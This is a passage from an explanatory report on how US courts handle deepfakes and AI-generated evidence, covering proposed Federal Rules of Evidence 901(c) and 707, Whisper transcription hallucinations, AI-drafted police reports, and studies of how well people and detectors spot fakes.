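The researchers could trace only four of the cases, and none produced a useful ruling on whether something was a deepfake. In one, the expert's report came too late. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip, which isn't really a deepfake problem. In a third, the court file showed no dispute about the evidence.

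The fourth is much more worrying. An informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led a grand jury to indict an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without saying why. The facts came out in open court only in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced in Texas for obstruction of justice. The researchers do not say that the informant used AI. But the case shows how little trace such a fake can leave, since anyone reading the innocent person's case file would have found an ordinary dismissal.

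The Center also asked judges how they would respond if a party objected that something was a deepfake. Among judges who had never faced such a challenge, 82 percent said they would require some initial showing before looking into it. Of the 679 who described what they would want, 42 percent mentioned minimal evidence, such as an affidavit (a sworn written statement). Another 35 percent would accept an argument that gave a reason for suspicion, and only 3 percent wanted expert evidence.

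So most judges would not investigate an objection made without evidence, but many would investigate on less evidence than the draft requires. The draft would make it harder for opponents to get an investigation from those judges. If they succeeded, though, the proponent would have to meet a higher standard than judges can impose now, however strong the evidence of fakery is.

Judges who had dealt with a challenge were less strict. Eight had required an initial showing and nine had not, though two of these seventeen had skipped the question about whether they had faced a challenge. Of the fifteen who said they had faced one, five wanted a new rule, compared with 55 percent of the judges without experience. Fifteen is a very small group, but this is some evidence that judges find these disputes more manageable in practice than they expect.

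### Few fakes or few discoveries?

The survey is good evidence that federal judges rarely hear deepfake challenges, but it is a poor guide to how many fakes reach the courts because it counted only challenges. The Center also asked only about images, video and audio, so a judge who had seen a dispute over forged text messages might reasonably have answered no.

Many of the likely cases would also fall outside the federal courts, because state courts handle most custody disputes and protective orders. Furman acknowledged that deepfakes might appear in state courts first. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse in the country. He said a judge would sign the restraining order "every single time". Judge Erica Yew told the same reporters that she believed AI fakes were much more common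 than publicly reported, and that she knew of no central place where courts could record them.

These experienced judges are giving impressions, though, and the published cases partly contradict them. In April 2026 Capra gave the committee a list of seven recent decisions that involved deepfake claims. The court found a deepfake in only one of them, *Mendones*, the case of the fake witness videos. Several of the other claims look weak. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over a fight with casino security said someone had inserted speech into the footage, and pointed to a jolt of about two and a half seconds. The judge watched the footage and found no sign of alteration. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (2026), a man alleged that prosecutors had convicted him with altered body camera video, but the court disposed of his claims on time limits and procedure.

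Fakes are probably still uncommon in federal trials, and courts probably miss some of them. The informant case and the high rate of guilty pleas are reasons to doubt that the number of challenges is close to the number of fakes, but nobody knows yet whether there are twice as many fakes as challenges or fifty times as many.

### What a wrongly accused person could show

The opponent's initial showing is the part of the draft most likely to fail an innocent person. At the May meeting, Shapiro asked how anyone could produce enough evidence to trigger the higher standard if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra conceded the difficulty but said there could be other signs, such as which device an item came from or where it sat among genuine items.

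Those signs help someone who has the device. Paul doesn't have Karen's phone, and Karen no longer has it either. Max Amyda, the defendant in the Iowa video case, had no recording device to examine and offered no other evidence that the video was fake, so the draft rule would not have helped him.

An accused person can always offer a sworn denial. Furman thought a defendant might meet the requirement quite easily with an affidavit swearing that he was not the person in a video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find the affidavit sufficient, and that simply claiming a deepfake would not be enough. They did not settle whether a sworn denial would suffice, and neither does the text of the draft.

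For a defendant without money, almost everything depends on whether a sworn denial is enough. If it is, anyone willing to swear one can trigger the higher standard. If it isn't, the draft treats the two sides unequally, because Karen's sworn word is enough to get the recording admitted under the low threshold but Paul's isn't enough to question it. Their statements aren't quite equivalent, though, because Karen can swear that she received the voicemail, while Paul can swear that he didn't leave it but can't know from experience that generative AI produced it. A judge who read the draft literally might hold that against him.

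A sworn denial also carries risks for a criminal defendant. Under Rule 104(d), testifying on a preliminary question does not subject him to cross-examination about the rest of the case, but the rule does not settle whether prosecutors can later use that testimony against him.

Some useful evidence costs little or nothing. A phone bill, work rota or dated receipt could show that the accused was somewhere else or made no call. A witness could describe the accuser's motive or an earlier false claim. Some judges in the survey said they would accept such indirect evidence, for instance proof that a person had never been to the place shown in a picture. It works best against a fake tied to a definite time and place. An innocent person has very little to contradict if the fake is a recording of an undated conversation in which someone admits to a crime.

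One argument for requiring an initial showing is that, without it, anyone could contest any genuine recording at no cost. *DeMissie* illustrates the expense of answering such a challenge. In response to one man's belief about a jolt in the footage, the casino's side submitted a forensic analyst's report, the police submitted a systems administrator's sworn statement, and the judge reviewed the video. A casino can afford that kind of response, but a woman with a phone recording of her husband's threats probably can't. If he could trigger the higher standard just by calling the recording a deepfake, he might keep out the only proof she has.

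The higher standard could also hurt innocent defendants, because it applies to their evidence too. Suppose Paul has a real video showing him at a concert at 11:40. If prosecutors find an expert who thinks it looks synthetic, Paul must persuade the judge that it is probably authentic, and his friend's word may no longer be enough. Prosecutors have much better access to experts than he does. One committee member worried mainly about defendants who might offer fake videos to discredit prosecution witnesses.

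Some initial showing is therefore necessary, but a person should be able to make it without an expert. A sensible rule would accept a specific sworn denial and at least one checkable fact, such as Paul's phone bill. It would also treat the accuser's failure to produce the original device as relevant, since otherwise a forger gains by getting rid of it. The committee could say this in its note without changing the draft's text. That would still not help someone who can offer only a denial, and there may be no way to help that person without also helping every guilty defendant.

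### From working draft to near shelving

The committee had declined to advance the deepfake rule, Rule 901(c), once before. In May 2025 it recommended a new Rule 707, on acknowledged AI output, for public comment, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). It kept Rule 901(c) as a working draft. Five commenters on Rule 707 also asked for a deepfake rule. They included Melissa Sims, the Florida nurse jailed over a disputed text, and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The Innocence Project warned that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene.

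At the meeting on May 7, 2026, members disagreed about whether to publish the draft for comment. One argued that judges have long experience with forgery and that presenting fake evidence is already a crime. Shapiro said the existing rules were adequate and that a new one would delay trials, force the government to hire experts and encourage parties to claim that evidence is fake. This is in tension with her suggestion that nobody could meet the draft's requirement. The Federal Public Defender on the committee wanted to publish, and another member said it would be a mistake not to be vigilant.

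Capra's best argument was that even if the committee had published the draft that summer, the rule could not have taken effect before December 1, 2028. The committee could publish the draft, watch the courts for a year and withdraw it if few cases appeared. A member objected that the public expects the committee to publish a rule only when it is ready to propose one. That is a fair point about procedure, but a year's delay seems much worse if deepfakes do become common.

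The committee took no vote. Its official position was that an amendment was not warranted "at least for now", mainly because so few courts had faced the problem. It would keep the draft in reserve in case that changed, and ask lawyers and technical experts for advice in the autumn. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants, wrote *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* for that consultation. The paper urged the committee to consider both whether the rules were necessary and whether they would be workable for litigants and companies.

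The committee discussed the draft with experts in Boston on October 15, 2026, but minutes do not yet appear to be public. The day after the meeting, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could challenge the courts. If courts cannot reliably detect deepfakes, that supports both sides of the committee's argument, because fakes become more dangerous but a judge also becomes less likely to spot them better than a jury would.

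Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. It cited concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee had not formally abandoned Rule 901(c) and could return to it, but a federal deepfake rule is now unlikely to take effect before the end of 2029.

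In the meantime, the low threshold applies in federal trials, even to an item the judge thinks is probably fake. States can write their own evidence rules without waiting for the federal committee, though many model theirs on the federal rules.

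## AI transcripts, enhanced recordings and proposed Rule 707

The federal evidence committee's second AI proposal, Rule 707, covers acknowledged AI output, meaning evidence that a party openly presents as the work of software. Such evidence can implicate an innocent person without anyone intending it. For example, a detective might run a noisy recording through a transcription program and tell the court so, but the transcript may contain a threat that nobody made. The draft deepfake rule would not help, because the transcript is what the detective claims it is.

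### How software turns sound into words

Researchers have studied Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, more closely than most such programs because anyone can download it. It cuts a recording into 30-second stretches and turns each into a chart of how loud the different pitches are from moment to moment. It then produces text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. For each piece, it estimates how probable each possible continuation is, given the sound and the text so far. If w₁ is the first word, w₂ the second and so on, the probability of a whole transcript is

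P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | sound) = P(w₁ | sound) × P(w₂ | w₁, sound) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, sound)

and the program looks for words that make this number high.

A transcription program identifies clear speech mostly by its sound, but when speech is unclear, it relies much more on which words usually go together. Suppose a mumble in "I left the ___ in the car" fits "gun" and "gum" equally well, but "gun" is three times as common in sentences like this. The program gives "gun" a probability of 75 percent and puts it in the transcript. Some products store a confidence score for each word, but printed transcripts usually omit the scores, so the guess looks the same as the words around it.

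Whisper should produce no text for silence, but it was trained on internet recordings paired with captions, which often contain words that nobody spoke. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. One transcript ended with a subtitle credit. In another, where a woman described her mother's death, Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much."

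Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested Whisper on sounds that contained no speech. One version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3 percent of them, according to a summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Much of this text was harmless, such as applause markers and animal noises, but it also included repeated acknowledgements, which could be serious in a police interview. If a detective says "You knew she was in the house" and the suspect stays silent, a transcript with an invented "yeah" would show the suspect agreeing.

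### Invented sentences in the 2024 Whisper study

The best-known study of this problem is *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. In spring 2023 they ran about 13,000 short clips from AphasiaBank through Whisper twice. AphasiaBank is a research collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text often changes from one run to the next, so they checked the clips whose two transcripts differed by hand.

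They found invented phrases or sentences in 187 clips, about 1.4 percent, and judged 38 percent of the inventions harmful, for example because they described violence. In one clip, a speaker said a boy was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had killed a number of people. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses. The method would have missed an invention that was the same both times, so the true rate may have been higher.

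Even a rate of 1.4 percent adds up over a long recording. An hour of speech makes 360 ten-second clips, so about five would contain invented text, and about two would contain harmful inventions. The number in a real interview could be much higher or lower, depending on the pauses and the noise.

These results describe software from 2023, and not all transcription programs had the problem. Koenecke's team tried the same 187 clips on competing services, including Google's and Amazon's, and found no comparable inventions. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, made no harmful inventions when its developers tested it on the recordings from her study, although it got stuck repeating words on ten of them. Researchers were still proposing new fixes for Whisper's inventions in September 2026. It is therefore hard to judge the reliability of an AI transcript without knowing the program's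 name and version.

### Whose words come out wrong

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the program inserts enough extra words. Every word counts equally, so changing "I didn't" to "I did" in a 1,000-word interview adds only a tenth of a percentage point.

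Transcription programs make many more errors with some people's speech than with others'. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), Whisper's error rate was 38.4 percent for people with aphasia and 25.0 percent for a comparison group. The worst results came when Whisper skipped long passages or invented large amounts of text. In 2020, Koenecke and other colleagues reported that five leading commercial systems got an average of 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers.

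*Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability* (2023), by Anjalie Field and colleagues, tested automatic transcription on body camera footage of traffic stops. After further training on such footage, the system had an error rate of 12 to 13 percent for officers and 44 to 49 percent for the people they had stopped, partly because the officer wears the microphone. A prosecutor reading such a transcript would see the officer's questions more or less as asked but the driver's answers badly garbled. The researchers also found it difficult to separate the speakers automatically. A program that assigns a passenger's words to the driver can implicate the driver even if it transcribes every word correctly.

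Newer systems make fewer errors overall, but that doesn't show that these gaps have closed. A system's accuracy on clear recordings is also a poor predictor of its accuracy on covert ones. In 2024 Debbie Loakes, a phonetician at the University of Melbourne, tested several systems on a good recording and on a poor one like those police obtain from hidden microphones. Some made no errors on the good recording, but Whisper, which did best on the poor one, got only half of the speech right.

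### Why playing the recording may not correct the error

The natural way to check a doubtful transcript is to listen to the recording. American judges often let jurors read a transcript while the audio plays, and tell them that the recording is the evidence and the transcript is only an aid. This practice relies on jurors noticing where the two differ.

Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician, has spent years testing that assumption. One experiment, which she published with Bruce Stevenson and Tony Marks in 2011, used a real emergency call from New Zealand. David Bain had called in 1994 to report that his family was dead. Years after his conviction for murdering them, a detective thought he heard Bain say "I shot the prick" in an unclear stretch of the call. Other listeners heard only breathing. Fraser's volunteers did not report that phrase when they heard the call without any suggestion.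 Once the researchers suggested it, many did hear it, and some continued to do so after learning of reasons to doubt it. (New Zealand's Supreme Court kept the disputed words out of Bain's retrial, and the jury acquitted him in 2009.)

*"Assisting" listeners to hear words that aren't there* (Fraser, 2018) reports a similar effect with a covert recording from an Australian murder case. A police transcript included the words "at the start we made a pact", which Fraser concluded the speaker had not said. People who listened without the transcript did not hear those words, but many accepted them after reading it.

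When speech is unclear, a listener's brain uses expectations to fill in the words, and the listener experiences this as simply hearing them. Psychologists call this effect priming. A juror who reads "we made a pact" in a transcript and then hears it in the recording will feel that she has checked the transcript for herself. Instructing her to rely on the recording is unlikely to help, because she believes she is already doing so. The judge and both lawyers have usually read the transcript too, so they can be primed in the same way.

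Fraser's experiments used unclear phrases, and a transcript is unlikely to make people mishear clear speech. She also tested transcripts and suggestions from people, not AI, but there is no obvious reason why a program's errors would prime listeners any less. They might even do so more, because a program, unlike a detective, seems to have no stake in getting a conviction. The phrases a program makes up are also fluent and grammatical, which makes them easy to hear in noise.

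### Police reports drafted from body camera audio

Police increasingly use AI to write reports as well as transcripts. Axon, a large supplier of body cameras, began selling a program called Draft One in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with gaps for details that the officer must add. The officer edits the draft and signs it.

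Errors can enter at both steps. When police in Heber City, Utah, tested such software, it produced a report stating that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. That mistake was harmless because nobody could believe it, but a more ordinary sentence from the television, such as "he pushed me", could survive an officer's quick review. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept reports written with AI. They mentioned an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene.

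The signed report then becomes the officer's own account. Months later the officer may remember the report better than the arrest, and will probably read it again before testifying. A defence lawyer who finds a damaging sentence needs to know whether the officer wrote it or failed to delete it. The first draft would show this, but Draft One did not keep it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that an Axon product manager had described this as a deliberate choice, to spare customers "disclosure headaches".

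A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, and to disclose on the report that they used AI. Elsewhere, the defense lawyer may have only the finished report and, if police still have it, the footage. Comparing them takes hours, and a public defender with a hundred clients will seldom do it before a plea.

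### The enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*

AI can add things to a picture much as it adds words to a transcript. Ordinary editing can brighten a dark video or enlarge part of it without adding detail. An AI enhancement program is trained on many sharp images and fills in plausible detail where the original is blurry. If a man in the original is holding a dark smudge, the program may sharpen it into something that looks more like a gun or more like a phone, even though the camera did not record enough to tell which it was.

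A Washington state court considered such a video in *State v. Puloka* (2024). Joshua Puloka faced murder charges over a 2021 shooting that killed three people outside a bar near Seattle. He said he had acted in self-defence. A bystander had filmed part of the event on a phone, and the defence wanted to show the jury a version that a video editor had enhanced with a commercial program from Topaz Labs.

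The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so the program had supplied roughly fifteen of every sixteen. The analyst also said the program had removed some information and changed the shapes of objects. The defence's editor had long experience in video production but no forensic training, and did not know what footage the company had used to train the program.

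Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts apply the *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept a new method, and the defence had not shown that forensic video analysts accepted this one. He wrote that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He also thought the video would confuse the issues, muddle the eyewitness testimony and lead to a trial within a trial about software that nobody could properly examine.

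The ruling seems right, although it went against the accused. Puloka could still use the original video, so he lost only the detail that the program had added. Prosecutors could also offer an enhanced video in which a smudge has become a gun, and the same reasoning would protect that defendant. But *Puloka* is one trial judge's decision, which other courts don't have to follow. McCullough also had an expert on each side to explain what the program did. If the police had enhanced the video and a poor defendant had no expert, the judge might never have heard about the added pixels.

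### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

In federal courts, Rule 702 already covers opinions that require special knowledge. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, the expert's methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the case. An expert who used AI to reach an opinion must show that the AI was reliable too.

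But Rule 702 regulates witnesses, and a party may offer the AI's output without an expert. Furman's committee gives the example of a facial recognition match offered by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract of a forthcoming article, reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). A judge could still exclude that testimony as misleading under Rule 403, and most probably would, but would have to rely on discretion.

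The committee published its first proposal to close the gap in August 2025. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explained that the proposal covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without a human expert. If the output would have counted as expert testimony from a person, a judge could admit it only if it met the requirements of Rule 702. The proposal exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

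### What the commenters objected to

Furman told the May meeting that the committee had held two hearings on Rule 707 and received 59 written comments by the deadline of February 16, 2026. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Many objected to the term "machine-generated" because it could cover emails and faxes. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free markets and limits on lawsuits, shared this objection and also argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers currently have no clear way to use AI output without an expert, and a rule that sets one out might seem to invite them to do so.

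Furman also reported complaints that the exemption for simple instruments was vague. A thermometer is simple, but a modern breath test device runs on software that few people understand.

Others wanted separate standards for machine-generated evidence. One submission to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its January hearing argued that judges should not have to adapt "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to algorithms. The committee replied that AI evidence would then face one standard when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

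The sharpest disagreement was about whether litigants were already offering AI evidence without experts. Elizabeth Shapiro told the May meeting that they were not, and that the Justice Department would therefore prefer to have no Rule 707. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, from the output of an AI tool that uses that copy to infer relationships between people. Both accounts could be partly true, since courts may rarely see a chatbot's conclusions but may admit the output of police software that ranks a suspect's contacts without anyone objecting. Defenders are also better placed than the Justice Department to notice evidence that hurts their clients.

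### The May 2026 redraft

Capra prepared three new versions for the May meeting. One required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable, and another also required an expert at the trial itself. Members preferred the third, which presumes that an expert is necessary but lets a judge accept other proof of reliability "in exceptional circumstances". According to its draft note, that proof could include convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

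The redraft writes the four requirements of Rule 702 into Rule 707 itself. It replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps. A party must also give the other side reasonable notice that it plans to offer AI evidence. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked on the rule from the start, wanted a good-cause exception to the notice requirement, because defendants may not know before trial that they will need an expert.

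The term "artificial intelligence" replaces "machine-generated". Its definition comes from a 2020 statute and covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives people set. Shapiro pointed out that her department uses a different definition.

The draft note is the most useful part of proposed Rule 707 for an innocent defendant. Under the note, judges should consider whether the system's training data represent "the population involved in the case at hand", and whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions. A defence lawyer could use this to ask how well a transcription program handles her client's accent on a body camera recording. Judges should also consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had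 access. If nobody can explain how a program reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show that the program has a low error rate.

### Where the proposal stands

The committee did not send the redraft out for comment. In May, members agreed unanimously to consider it alongside the deepfake rule at the autumn meeting in Boston, but no record of what they decided there about Rule 707 appears to be public yet. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the meeting's opening panel, which was about deepfakes. Law360 reported that officials were slowly moving towards shelving the AI project, which seems to mean both rules.

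According to Bellin's abstract, the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period". This is true of the 2025 text, but the committee has not formally abandoned the redraft. The redraft's changes are substantial enough to require another round of public comment, so it could hardly take effect before December 2029. Bellin adds that the states have not agreed on a solution either.

He would instead expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them outside court, and the same limit would apply to a program's output. The exceptions to the hearsay rule would admit reliable output. Furman's committee thinks the present rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's plan would work well for the officer who quotes ChatGPT.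 It is less clear how it would separate a good transcription program from a bad one, since several hearsay exceptions depend on reasons a person would tell the truth, such as speaking in the shock of the moment.

### Which of these problems the rule would reach

Proposed Rule 707 may well not cover an AI transcript offered without an expert, because it applies only to output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it. Courts don't usually treat writing down an English conversation as expert work, and anyone who has listened carefully to the recording can vouch for a transcript. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the program did only what a typist does. The defence could answer that the program predicts words, and that nobody can judge those predictions without knowing how it works. When the recording is noisy, the defence has the better argument, but the draft rule does not settle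 the point. The rule more clearly covers an AI translation, because a human translator normally testifies as an expert.

Even if the rule did apply, prosecutors could have a detective listen to the recording, correct the AI transcript and testify to the corrected version. The evidence would then count as the detective's testimony, even though the AI transcript had already primed him to hear its wording. The redrafted rule does not address this.

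An enhanced video is a better fit, since a person who reconstructed missing detail would have to explain the method as an expert. But the definition covers predictions, recommendations and decisions and, unlike the one in the draft deepfake rule, does not mention images or other content. To apply the rule, a judge would have to treat the added pixels as predictions, which is a fair description of how the programs work. The rule would not have applied in a case like Puloka's even in federal court, because the defence offered an expert witness, whom Rule 702 already covers. It would matter when an officer plays an enhanced clip without an expert witness.

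AI-drafted police reports would mostly fall outside the rule. Prosecutors usually can't put a police report before the jury in a criminal trial because it is hearsay, so it affects the trial through the officer's testimony. Most of the harm happens earlier, when the report supports an arrest or a defendant pleads guilty because of it, and the evidence rules don't apply at those stages.

The clearest case is a score from a deepfake detector. A printout with a 94 percent likelihood that a voicemail is synthetic is a prediction on a technical question, and a person who gave that opinion would need to qualify as an expert. Under the redraft, Paul, the man accused over the cloned voicemail, could not simply show the jury a result from a free website. He would ordinarily need an expert to show that the detector works on short, compressed phone audio. Prosecutors who used a detector to attack his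 concert video would face the same requirement, but they can more easily afford an expert.

Under Rule 104(a), a judge deciding most questions of admissibility can consider material that would be inadmissible before a jury. If the draft deepfake rule were in force, a judge deciding whether the voicemail was probably authentic could look at the detector's score without an expert, but would have to decide how far to trust it.

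## How well people and software detect fakes

Paul's lawyer could try to show that Karen's voicemail is fake by asking the jurors to judge it by ear, running the file through a detection program, or hiring a forensic examiner if Paul can pay for one. Researchers have tested ordinary listeners and software on similar tasks, but there is much less evidence about how well examiners do.

### Voice clones

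Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested 604 listeners on the voices of 220 American speakers. Farid is the specialist police consulted about the Eiswert recording. The researchers cloned each voice from only two recordings, using a cheap commercial service, ElevenLabs, and had the clones speak words that the real people had also recorded.

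About half of the listeners heard two clips in a row, with different words, and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that AI might be involved. When both clips were real and came from one person, the typical listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, listeners said "same" about 80 percent of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same" only 11 percent of the time.

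These listeners were good at telling voices apart, but the clones still fooled them. An impostor who only sounded a bit like Paul probably would not have. People's skill at telling voices apart may explain why the law has long trusted them to identify a voice.

The other listeners heard one clip at a time and knew that some were AI-generated. They recognised 61 percent of the clones as AI and 67 percent of the real voices as real, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. They therefore mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes, and jurors who did no better would disbelieve many real threats.

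The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did somewhat better with longer ones, so Karen's 14 seconds might help a little. But the clones date from 2024, and the technology has presumably improved since then. The listeners also didn't know the speakers. Someone who had lived with Paul for years might do better, though the study didn't test this.

Training may not make people much better at detecting fake speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate. Earlier researchers had found that people judged AI-generated faces more human than real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) did not find this effect with voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*.

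### Photographs, video and text

Barrington and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated still portraits from real ones. Accuracy on video varies much more, from slightly better than chance to above 80 percent for speeches by politicians.

In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake? (2026)*, 24 people judged whether video clips really showed the person named. They were right 81 percent of the time, but they accepted over a quarter of the fakes and rejected about 12 percent of the genuine clips. On one selected group of fakes, they were right 46 percent of the time. These figures are rough because the study had so few participants, but the spread suggests that an average score is a poor guide to how well people would judge any particular fake.

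Text has no face or voice to examine. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with both a human and an AI model, GPT-4.5. When the model had instructions to play a persona, they picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. A jury instead has to decide whether a particular person wrote a message. Jurors who have never read that person's messages can't judge this from the style unless someone gives them real ones for comparison.

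### How far a laboratory resembles a trial

Participants in experiments usually know they are looking for fakes, which gives them an important advantage over jurors. This was true even in *Can You Trust What You See? (2026)*, which comes unusually close to a legal dispute. The researchers told its 136 volunteers that some images might be AI-generated, then had them judge photographs of the kind people submit as evidence. Jurors get no such warning unless someone objects to the exhibit.

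Many experiments also use famous people. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together (2026)* judged short videos of public figures and could use what they already knew about the speaker or the event, whereas jurors are not supposed to know anything about the defendant.

In other ways jurors have an advantage, because they can hear a recording several times and discuss it with each other. They also hear the other evidence, which may well be more informative than the sound. The 61 percent figure therefore doesn't reliably predict how often juries would go wrong. No published experiment seems to have tested judges, so Capra's expectation that they will be better than jurors at spotting deepfakes is still a guess.

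Some evidence suggests that a deepfake can influence people even after they are warned that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 75 people saw a deepfake of a man named John Carter after a specific warning that it was fake, and another 100 saw a control video with no information about his guilt. When asked whether he was guilty, the warned group's average answer was close to "maybe yes", while the control group's was near "impossible to say".

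This result is worrying for a defendant who manages to expose a fake in front of the jury. But the control group heard no accusation, so the accusation itself, rather than the video, could explain part of the result. Some warned viewers may also have disbelieved the warning.

Another set of experiments used a deepfake of a witness. In one of them, with 1,250 British adults, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or in a way meant to undermine her. The paper's title, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, states the main finding. Paul's lawyer would want both to call the voicemail fake and to attack Karen's honesty, and the experiment suggests that attacking her honesty may add less than lawyers expect. However, the witness in the experiment was a deepfake, whereas Karen is a real person whom the jury can watch under cross-examination.

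### How detection software works

A deepfake detector is usually a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Its developers give it many thousands of files labelled "real" or "fake", and it adjusts its internal settings until its answers mostly match the labels. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection (2023)* covers approaches ranging from features people can perceive to features the software learns for itself. The learned features are often more accurate, but they are hard to explain to a jury. Some AI tools also hide a watermark in their output, but detectors usually have to work without one.

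A detection program gives each file a score, often between 0 and 1, and labels the file fake if the score is above a threshold the developer chose. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. A score of 0.94 means that the file looks much more like the fakes in the program's training examples than like the real files. It does not normally mean a 94 percent chance that the file is fake, and the training examples may not resemble a voicemail from a custody dispute.

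Many of the traces that detectors learn to spot are too faint for people to notice, such as tiny regularities in the pixels or in the high frequencies of a voice. Messaging apps compress files by discarding detail that people won't miss, which can include these traces. Playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and recording it on a phone also makes it harder to detect, because the new file contains a real microphone's noise and a real room's echo on top of whatever remains of the original traces. A forger could do this without knowing that it hinders detection, for instance to make a clip sound secretly recorded.

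New generators leave different traces from older ones, so a detector trained on last year's fakes may miss newer ones.

### What happened when researchers tested detectors on real fakes

Many detectors have scored almost perfectly on the collections of fakes that researchers make for testing. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead tested detectors on material that people had found online in 2024 and flagged as suspicious. The collection had 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages.

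The researchers measured performance mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses about half its AUC is left doing little better than guessing. For freely available detectors, the average AUC was 48 percent lower than on the older tests for audio and 45 percent lower for images. The paper reports a 50 percent fall for video, although the scores it lists for three video programs imply about 41 percent. One audio detector, AASIST, fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

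Commercial detectors did better. These are the results for the best one in each category, in versions from late 2024:

| Type of file | Overall accuracy | Share of fakes it caught | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | 89% |
| Images | 82% | 71% | 99% |

The audio result is probably too favourable. When the researchers could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. The detectors were therefore scored partly against labels that depended on their own results. The researchers also left out files that a detector could not process or that their team could not classify.

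However, people had submitted much of the material because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so it was harder to judge than an average file. The test is therefore more relevant to courts, where the parties rarely argue about obvious fakes.

Even after the researchers retrained the free audio detectors on part of the new collection, background music cut their accuracy by about 18 percent, mostly by making them miss fakes. Video detectors did worse when only some of the faces were fake, or when the forger had changed an object or a place instead of a face. Adding a gun to real footage of a defendant would produce this harder kind of fake.

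More recent tests have found similar weaknesses. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection (2026)* reviews one test in which simple changes in quality defeated most freely available detectors, and another in which the accuracy of leading detectors fell towards chance on AI images that had fooled people. The paper also presents a new detector, so its authors have a reason to stress other detectors' failings, but the results they cite come from other groups. Both detectors and generators have no doubt improved since 2024.

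### Why a screenshot gives a detector almost nothing

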